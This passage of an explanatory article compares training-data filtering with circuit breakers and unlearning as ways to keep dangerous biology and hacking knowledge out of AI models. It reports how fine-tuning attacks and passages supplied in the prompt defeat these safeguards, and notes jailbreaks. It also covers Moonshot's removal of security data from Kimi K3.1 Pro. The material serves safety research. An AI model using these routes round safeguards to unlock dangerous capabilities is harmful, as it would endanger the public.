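The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breakers or similar training. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. By contrast, Che and colleagues reversed unlearning within 16 steps. The experiments aren't directly comparable, but both fit the idea that safeguards added by later training mostly hide knowledge, while filtering prevents a model from acquiring it.

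A determined attacker could train for longer, since the fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than computing time, because the dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests. Truly dangerous material would probably be even harder to assemble.

Filtering fails when the prompt contains the missing information. The filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when they were given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breakers helped against this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. This weakness matters more as models gain access to search tools, although a person who can find the right document may not need much help from the model.

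Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests does not. Filtering therefore can't replace training a model to refuse.

The largest public example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026. Moonshot removed security-related data from the model's general training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept ordinary programming (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, allowing three attempts at each. The released model succeeded on 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with the security data included succeeded on 90.5%. The previous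 model, K3, had succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The effect may be small partly because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, whose original training had already taken place. Hacking also draws on general programming ability, so there may be no small set of documents to remove. Anthropic thinks any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5 likely comes from its general capabilities and not from targeted training. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Claude Opus 5 also improved a lot on dangerous cyber tasks, although Anthropic had not trained it on them.

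Moonshot's goal was limited. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored lower than that, but would have exceeded it without the removal.
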